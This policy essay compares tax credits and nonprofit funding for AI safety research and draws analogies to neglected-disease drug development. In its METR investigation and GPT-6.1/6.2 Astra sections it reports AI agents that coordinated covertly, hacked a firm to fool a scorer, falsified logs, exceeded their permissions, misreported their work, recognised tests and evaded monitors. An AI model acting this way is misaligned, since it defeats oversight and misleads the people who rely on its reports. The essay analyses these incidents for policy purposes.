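Frontier developers differ in how soon they could use a tax credit. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising and could use one immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their history. Their rapid sales growth may be changing this, but a newly profitable company can usually deduct earlier losses and pay little tax for some time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its tax returns, so outsiders can't tell exactly what a credit would be worth to them.

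A non-refundable credit would therefore favor companies with another profitable business, whether or not they do the best safety research. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, so that the government pays a loss-making developer in cash, or transferable, so that the developer can sell it to a company that owes tax. The UK's vaccine relief paid cash to small loss-making companies, so a refundable credit is possible. But if the government is going to pay an AI company cash for safety research, it could give the same money as a grant and choose the research itself.

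### The tax support developers already have

Developers can already get tax relief for safety research, because the general US rules for research apply to it. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that the research deduction and the research credit together saved US companies more than $100 billion in 2021. The 2025 tax law again lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, after several years when they had to spread those costs over five years. In *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn’t a Victory, It’s a Reset*, Leahey describes this change as a repair and wants Congress to make research incentives more durable.

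These general rules don't favor safety. At a 21 percent tax rate, a profitable company that deducts a dollar of research pays 79 cents after tax, whether the research makes its model safer or more powerful. This equal treatment is the strongest reason for a separate credit. A credit of 25 cents per dollar of safety research would lower its cost to 54 cents and leave other research at 79, assuming the company could still deduct the full dollar.

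But developers also want much larger subsidies for building AI. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to help extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, AI server makers, and electrical grid equipment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives the rate as 25 percent and notes that the change would probably need a vote in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives it as 35 percent, because the 2025 tax law raised the rate for newer projects. According to Business Day (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the request in November and argued that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the business. A critical column, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, notes that data centers already get tax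 breaks from US states.

A 35 percent credit on a single $10 billion data center would be worth $3.5 billion. ARI's credit on $100 million of safety research would be worth $25 million, or 1/140 as much. A government that granted both would reduce the cost of safety research, but it would reduce the cost of the race to build more powerful AI even more.

Cheaper computing power can help safety, since safety researchers need it too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) uses a mathematical model of competing developers to study subsidies for computing power. Subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but subsidizing one that cares only somewhat more could often make it worse. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be careful with subsidies that a developer can spend on anything. A safety credit is better targeted,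 although the developer can still spend the money it saves on other things.

### What became of the proposals

ARI hoped to get its credit into the budget package that became the 2025 tax law. The law passed without it, and neither ARI's proposal nor Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's seems to have become a bill since. This is weak evidence about their merits, because Congress has passed hardly any AI legislation. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI bills listed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent (Steptoe, 2026).

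Arbel's case for rewards was partly political. In April 2026 he argued that Washington had little interest in restricting AI companies, and that senators could support a tax credit without having to argue for restrictions. By the summer, Washington was already becoming more open to such rules. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill, which would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organizations.

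In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Democrats want to tax AI developers rather than subsidize them. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes a House bill that would use such a tax to pay for a new office to prevent mass unemployment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement problems among the difficulties of taxing AI, and a credit has similar problems.

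Congress could also attach conditions to tax breaks that companies already receive. Senator Mark Warner has proposed requiring data centers to meet efficiency and sustainability standards to keep their tax benefits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A similar requirement for safety research would cost the government nothing extra. It would also give developers more reason to comply than a small new credit would, because they would have more to lose.

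If the FRONTIER Act passes, it could make a safety credit easier to run, since its independent reviewers might also be able to check what developers claim as safety research. But the government would have to exclude work the act requires from the credit, or developers could claim 25 percent of the cost of obeying the law.

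## The case for funding mission-driven AI safety organizations

Governments and donors can pay people outside AI companies to do safety research, instead of lowering the cost of that research for the companies. Most of the money would go to mission-driven AI safety organizations, which exist to reduce the risks from advanced AI. They are usually nonprofits and don't fund themselves by selling frontier models.

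### Who they are and who pays them

Some of these organizations are evaluators, which test what AI models can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Others, such as FAR.AI and LawZero, do technical research on how to make AI systems safe. Funders include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy that has supported AI safety since 2015, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that created a fund called the Alignment Project.

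The Alignment Project has more than £27 million and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It funds projects in fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

METR is funded mainly by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant shared with RAND, a research institute. METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free computing. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. This rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who heads METR, wrote that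 it was open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists its larger donations in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million for which the list gives dollar amounts, with nearly half of its giving in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch AI is only partly a mission-driven safety organization, because it also does paid work for developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is neutral on whether AI progress is good. But its finances show how heavily a nonprofit in this field can depend on one donor. PDPs suffered when the Gates Foundation cut its grants, and a similar change of mind at Coefficient Giving would cost Epoch AI nearly all of its grant income.

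### Research that developers have little reason to do

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which sets out Coefficient Giving's reasons for funding this work, Berger and Oehlsen argue that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety. This is a reason for somebody else to pay, but a tax credit for companies would also address it. The case for funding nonprofits therefore has to be that they will do useful work that developers wouldn't do even with a subsidy.

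Some research produces results that companies would not welcome. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomized trial in which METR found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. Frontier developers sell those tools. A 25 percent credit is unlikely to persuade a company to test whether its customers overrate its product, and even less likely to persuade it to publish evidence that they do.

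Another is work that covers several developers at once. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed evidence the companies hadn't made public. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. The report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer normally sees only its own incidents and has little reason to show them to a rival. METR could compare incidents across developers, much as a PDP can compare compounds from competing drug companies.

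Nonprofits and universities can also work on theory that may not help any developer's next model. OpenAI concedes that developers have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. Outside research also provides insurance in case developers all rely on similar methods and their safety research fails together when those methods stop working on more capable models.

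OpenAI's £5.6 million grant to the Alignment Project probably produced more additional research per pound than a tax credit would have. Experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, and the grant let the fund accept more of them. At the fund's usual grant sizes, the money pays for between five and 112 extra projects.

Finally, a nonprofit usually has no stake in whether a model comes out on time. METR loses no sales if its findings delay a release, whereas a developer's own safety staff work for a company that would. Being a nonprofit doesn't guarantee this, though. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. That may be a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch AI gains when those companies do well.

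### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate at its offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

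OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and ended with about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR didn't take payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the material.

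The agents were supposed to work separately. METR found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The test's design also contributed. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat.

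METR's most useful conclusion was that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The motive matters for preventing another attack, because removing the impossible tasks might have reduced it a lot, while better protection for the answers would have had little effect on it.

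METR also found that agents had falsified the logs of their own actions in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

The investigation could not have happened without OpenAI, which held the transcripts and employed the people who could explain them. OpenAI also set its scope. METR could look at events between June 26 and July 13 and answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had led to it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

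The first of those omissions soon became important, because California sued OpenAI and the state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR couldn't have checked that claim under its agreement. Unlike a state, which can ask a court to order a company to hand over documents, a nonprofit has to wait for the company to invite it.

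The investigators couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents either, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it. The three investigators also had only six days to review 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

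OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

If METR had refused OpenAI's terms for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents were thinking. METR's future access does depend on OpenAI's goodwill, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report argued that nobody should call such a report independent for that reason. METR's report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked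 Hugging Face* (2026). METR spends many of its pages on what it couldn't establish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR used to have much weaker terms. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* warns against treating those tests as audits.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to go much further and embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for embedding them. Outsiders have usually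 tested models shortly before release, and no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, its six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can redact passages only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. The team can't see customer data or legal advice, and usually can't see the design of the models, because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's rivals. Working with every developer therefore gives each one a reason to withhold information.

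OpenAI announced its own program a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
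| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

These projects are fairly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

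Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI hasn't provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

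*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavorable and let Apollo explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. Mowshowitz seems right to conclude that OpenAI chose good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, and that it has still not kept Altman's promise.

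Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the case will probably hesitate before telling an evaluator anything awkward.

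All of this access is voluntary, so a developer can narrow or end it. Supporters of outside evaluation can reply that this is a reason to pass a law, not to give up on evaluators. The independent reviews in the proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, could go ahead without a developer's invitation. But the reviews would still need people to carry them out, so evaluators would still need funding.

### Pay and computing power

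Barnes names hiring as the main limit on METR's research. Fundraising in turn limits hiring, because AI companies' pay has been rising so fast.

Lower pay does have the advantage that each researcher costs donors less. Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year at a nonprofit and $1 million at a frontier developer. (These numbers are invented and leave out computing.) A 25 percent tax credit would cost the government $250,000 for each researcher at the developer, including some who would have had the job without the credit. If half of them would have, the government pays $500,000 for each additional researcher. The credit costs less per additional researcher than funding the nonprofit only if more than five in six of the subsidized jobs are new. In the earlier example of a credit with an elasticity of 1, only a quarter of the subsidized research was new, so each additional researcher would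 cost $1 million.

The comparison assumes that the two researchers are equally good. If the best people all leave for the companies, a nonprofit may save money on salaries but get less done. But some researchers prefer a nonprofit because of its mission, as some doctors prefer Médecins Sans Frontières, and others have left AI developers because they distrust the companies.

Computing power is a harder problem. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days. At that rate, the computing for 42 such investigations would have used up nearly all of METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project. Donors could pay for the computing so that METR didn't need free access, but then charitable money would go to the company under investigation. It seems better to accept the free computing and disclose it, as METR does. A public funder can provide computing for research that doesn't need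 a developer's own models, and the Alignment Project already offers it to some of its projects.

### Money from the companies being judged

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. That means Accenture doesn't meet the standard a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter: an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer it assesses.

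Goodfire, also on OpenAI's list, raises a similar doubt. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Anthropic expects nonprofit evaluators to use their own funds. This is the most practical argument for donors to support them, because if donors don't pay for evaluations, developers will pay for them or nobody will.

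OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is less worrying. OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence which projects the fund chooses, and a mathematician with a grant to study complexity theory isn't evaluating OpenAI. The fund could still become reluctant to offend a donor that provides a fifth of its money. Even so, a similar arrangement could pay for evaluations. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could contribute to a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators and set their questions.

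### Which of them resemble a PDP

METR, Apollo Research and LawZero are closer to independent laboratories than to PDPs, because they mostly do their own research, while a PDP pays others to develop its products.

Coefficient Giving mainly makes grants, and in its early years in AI safety it gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks. Berger and Oehlsen consider this a strength. They mention two studies by groups they had funded. One found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other found that the models added little to the risk of a biological attack. This approach to grantmaking is a good way to learn about a problem that nobody understands well, but it is also close to what the people at Bellagio complained about in HIV research, where public money followed researchers' own ideas.

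The Alignment Project comes somewhat closer. It has a broad portfolio, outside experts review the proposals, and its projects can get expert support as well as money. But researchers propose the projects, and OpenAI's description of the fund mentions no particular product it is trying to obtain and no reviews at which it would stop a project.

Berger and Oehlsen describe AI safety as something companies underinvest in, and in the same essay they list products for neglected diseases among the goods that lack large markets. But they don't suggest that AI safety should copy the PDPs.

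A mission-driven AI safety organization might start by specifying a test that reveals whether a model is hiding its intentions. It would pay several teams to build one, try the tests on models the teams had never seen, and stop funding the teams whose tests failed. It would also need frontier developers to agree in advance to use whichever test worked. Getting that agreement might be the hardest part, because a developer has little reason to commit to a test that its next model could fail.

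## Where the comparison between medicines and AI safety holds and where it fails

A donor who admires fexinidazole might conclude that AI safety needs its own DNDi. No company would pay to finish the drug, so a nonprofit developed it with donors' money, Sanofi made the tablets, and a randomized trial established that they worked. For the same approach to succeed in AI safety, five premises have to hold:

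1. The research has no paying market.
2. A nonprofit can do it.
3. The nonprofit can hand over the result to the people who would use it.
4. Those people will adopt it.
5. Somebody can tell whether it worked.

All five premises held for fexinidazole, but AI safety research is so varied that most of them hold for only part of it.

### Which safety research has a market

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

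Paying customers would notice these faults. A company that has an AI agent build a financial model wants a true account of what the agent did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fix the problem, whereas drug companies don't lose sales because sleeping sickness lacks a good treatment. OpenAI cancelled a release over the failure, and the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

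OpenAI may have been concerned about lawsuits or new laws as well as customers. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another of its models had got into Australia's health system database, so one more incident could have led to either.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, gives some idea of how far these pressures go. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds a lot like one of the faults that sank GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Customers would find it hard to notice either change.

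Other safety work mainly benefits people who never use the product. When a model refuses to help someone make a pathogen, the refusal protects possible victims but does nothing for the developer's other customers, who may be annoyed when the same safeguard blocks an innocent question about biology.

Sleeping sickness drugs lack a market because the patients can't afford them. AI safety work lacks one even though many of the people at risk from AI have money, because they have no way to pay a developer to be careful. Anyone who did pay would also protect everyone else, so each person has a reason to wait for others to pay.

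Even when safety work sells, developers may not share it. Arbel points out that a developer that shares a breakthrough bears the whole cost while its rivals use the method for free. If safety attracts customers, the developer has a reason to keep the method secret, whereas a nonprofit would publish it.

The line between commercial and non-commercial work also moves, as it has with diseases. G-FINDER (2025) links the rapid growth in companies' dengue drug research to climate change, which has made the disease seem "much closer to home". Trachoma made no such move, and research funding for it fell to zero. (Even dengue is hardly rich. Ravelo reports that money for dengue tests, vaccines and treatments remains limited.)

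Deception by AI models may be becoming a problem that firms have a commercial reason to solve, as dengue did. Developers now sell agents that work for long periods without supervision, and customers need to trust the agents' reports. The counterpart to trachoma would be a failure that no customer has met yet, or one that hurts only other people. Firms have little commercial reason to study such failures, so donors who want to fund research that firms would not do anyway should look there.

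### Doing the research and handing it over

OpenAI argues that developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. Supporters of nonprofits can reply that DNDi had no compound library or factory of its own and used those of other organizations.

However, the comparison fails on timing, because a drug compound stays the same during development and a frontier model may be out of date before a nonprofit has finished negotiating access to it. A simple new drug takes about 11 years to get from preclinical work to the end of Phase 3, and fexinidazole was the same molecule even after decades on a shelf. If an AI developer releases a new version every two months, a two-year research grant will span 12 versions.

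Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them. Ball therefore wants to regulate companies rather than individual models. For the same reason, donors could favor research that will remain useful after current models are replaced, such as theory or methods for investigating incidents at any developer.

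The speed of AI research also has an advantage. DNDi had to follow its patients for 18 months to find out whether the parasite had come back, while the AI agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers could train a small model in about half an hour. A nonprofit that can run experiments this quickly can drop a failing project within weeks, so it may have less need than a PDP for ten-year grants and more need for money it can move quickly.

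A safety method is easier for a nonprofit to hand over than a medicine in one respect, because it is information. The nonprofit can publish it without finding a factory or asking a company to donate tablets indefinitely. But a training method that works on a small public model may not work on a frontier model, and only a developer can build it into a frontier model's training.

Safety research can also make models more capable, which has no real counterpart in medicine. Sales of the more capable model then help pay for a more powerful successor. If a nonprofit publishes such a method, every developer gets the improvement, so a donor who wanted to reduce risk might instead speed up the race between developers.

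The two goals conflicted in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorized limits.

A donor can deal with much of this problem by asking who else would pay. If a method makes a model more useful, a developer will probably invent it eventually, so the donor can fund something else. This rule will occasionally reject a method that would have done a lot of good, but those are the methods that developers are most likely to pursue themselves.

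### Whether developers will use it

An AI developer that adopts a safety method may fall behind its rivals, whereas a clinic that gives patients a malaria drug doesn't lose business to other clinics. The drug also has buyers waiting for it, such as the Global Fund.

Suppose a safety check would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $200 million in sales that would go to competitors. The developer will skip the check if it saves the developer only $50 million in expected losses, even if it would save everyone else $1 billion. If every developer had to run the check, none would lose sales to another, and each would come out $50 million ahead. The lack of demand for such checks is partly a coordination problem, which neither a grant nor a tax credit solves.

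Arbel is more optimistic and gives the example of Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let other carmakers copy it, and built a reputation for safety. But by Arbel's own dates, US law didn't require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and wearing three-point belts took decades to become normal. Adoption was slow even though the belt was free to copy, cheap and visibly useful, and most AI safety methods have fewer of these advantages.

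Laws that require audits could create some of the demand. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work.

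This creates more demand for auditors than for safety methods. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A nonprofit's method could become part of the audit that way, but only after most developers had accepted it, when it would no longer need much help. A developer whose framework makes few commitments can also pass the audit without doing much.

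The penalties are also small. They are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while skipping the safety check is worth $150 million to the developer in the invented example.

The Illinois audits might not begin, because a bill in Congress could block them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But in November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, outlined a new version that would allow stricter state laws.

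Some federal proposals would create much stronger demand for safety methods, because a developer that could lose a model for months has good reason to adopt a method that prevents this. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which registered evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

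**Public purchasing.** A government could also use its buying power to promote safety, as in Arbel's proposal to favor safer developers for federal contracts. This only partly resembles the Global Fund, which pays for medicine on behalf of patients who could not. A government buying AI services would be one customer among many, adding a safety condition to something it wanted anyway. If a developer gets 4 percent of its revenue from the government, it will accept a condition that costs it 1 percent of its revenue, but not one that costs 10 percent.

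Anthropic's experience suggests that a frontier developer can survive losing a government customer. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and by November Anthropic was days from going public.

The best reply to the worry about adoption is that only perhaps half a dozen developers have to adopt a safety method, whereas DNDi's pills have to reach scattered villages through several health ministries. Some methods will also cost developers almost nothing to use. A developer may also agree to use a method before the research starts, when refusing would be embarrassing and the cost still seems far off.

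### Making developers pay for harm

Nobody causes sleeping sickness for profit, so there is nobody to sue or tax for it. Frontier AI developers, however, earn money from work that creates the risks safety research is meant to reduce. This difference weakens the case for both kinds of subsidy.

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. When a factory pollutes a river, they usually propose making it compensate the people downstream, limiting what it can discharge, or taxing each ton, rather than starting by paying it to study filters. The factory then has a reason to find the cheapest way to pollute less, including producing less.

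Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million. Safety work costing $100 million would lower the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected damage to $100 million. If the developer doesn't have to pay for the damage, it has no financial reason to do the work. A 25 percent tax credit would lower the cost to $75 million, but the developer would still get no financial return. If the developer is liable for all the damage, the work reduces its expected liability by $400 million, which gives it a financial reason to spend the $100 million.

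Liability also discourages developers from releasing models that aren't worth the risk, which a research subsidy can't do. If the model would earn only $150 million, the developer would have to spend $100 million on safety and still face another $100 million in expected damage, so it wouldn't release the model.

Liability is limited by what a company can pay. A developer worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, however much damage its model does. The safety work is therefore worth only $40 million to that developer, and it won't spend $100 million on it. A lawsuit would also be of little use after the worst kind of disaster.

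A tax on risk avoids this by charging in advance, but officials would have to measure the risk of each model, which nobody knows how to do. To write a rule, lawmakers would have to know which safety work to demand. Arbel argues that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt yet, and that subsidized research could find out what a later law should require. This is the best reply to the economists, because someone has to pay for the research behind a good rule, and developers have little reason to speed it up.

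Under Ball's proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by private certifiers that the government authorizes, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could require a nonprofit's safety method, so every developer that signed up would have to use it. But the offer attracts developers only if they expect to lose such lawsuits, and the victims of misuse would lose their claims against the developer. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, which might reward the most lenient one, although Ball's plan includes safeguards against this.

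The other argument for subsidies is political. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel consider rules largely unavailable, but that looks less true than it did. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describes talks on making developers show that they take reasonable precautions, and Lau and colleagues report that a business leaders' group has called for AI liability rules. But President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither a Utah Republican nor a privacy advocate at a December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

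### How anyone would know it worked

Researchers testing fexinidazole could count the patients who were free of the parasite after 18 months, and a regulator then decided whether the result was good enough. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is safe. On the December panel, Matt Schruers said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He heads a trade association for tech companies, which would benefit from a long debate about definitions, but he has a point.

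Unlike a parasite in a drug trial, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra is increasingly aware of when it is being tested, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test passes every safe model and catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognize it and behave well, that chance rises to 5.8 percent.

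Mowshowitz argues that if a new model gets similar alignment scores while the tests become more misleading, OpenAI is doing worse at alignment. That's plausible, but the scores alone can't show it, because a model as safe as the previous one would also get similar scores.

Rare disasters are hard to detect even if the model doesn't recognize the test. If an agent completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a day would cause about 300 disasters a day.

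A drug trial with a few hundred patients is unlikely to detect a side effect that affects one in 10,000 people, so health workers keep watching for side effects after the drug is approved. Reports of AI incidents could serve the same purpose, and the Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious one. But a rare side effect harms one patient at a time, while a single AI failure could harm many people before anyone reports it.

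A PDP tests whether one drug cures one disease, not whether a patient will stay healthy. Safety researchers can ask similarly narrow questions, such as how many hidden goals a test finds in small models trained to have them. A good result wouldn't prove that any frontier model is safe, but such measurements would be enough to decide which projects to stop. Donors can also fund the design of better tests, which would make liability, rules and taxes easier to apply.

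### Spending $30 million two ways

Suppose a government has $30 million to get new AI safety methods into use. It can spend the money on a 25 percent tax credit for developers or give it to a nonprofit that manages a portfolio of projects. Which option works better depends on the size of these differences. Nobody has measured how much extra safety work a credit would produce or how often developers adopt outsiders' methods, so all the inputs below are assumptions.

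| | Tax credit | Nonprofit portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | $30 million | $30 million |
| Research it supports | $120 million | $30 million |
| Additionality | 25% | 90% |
| Additional research | $30 million | $27 million |
| Cost per finished method, including failures | $6 million | $3 million |
| Additional methods | 5 | 9 |
| Share that a developer adopts | 80% | 30% |
| Additional methods in use | 4 | 2.7 |

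The 25 percent additionality follows from an elasticity of 1, an assumption that is fairly favorable to the credit. The nonprofit's figure is below 100 percent because some other donors might give less once the government pays. Developers' methods cost twice as much as the nonprofit's here because developers' researchers earn more. Developers adopt most of their own methods because they choose projects that suit their models.

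On these assumptions, the credit gets more methods into use, even though the nonprofit produces nearly twice as many. The nonprofit would match the credit if 4 of its 9 methods were adopted, a rate of 44 percent. If a law or an advance agreement raised its adoption rate from 30 to 50 percent, the nonprofit would get more methods into use than the credit.

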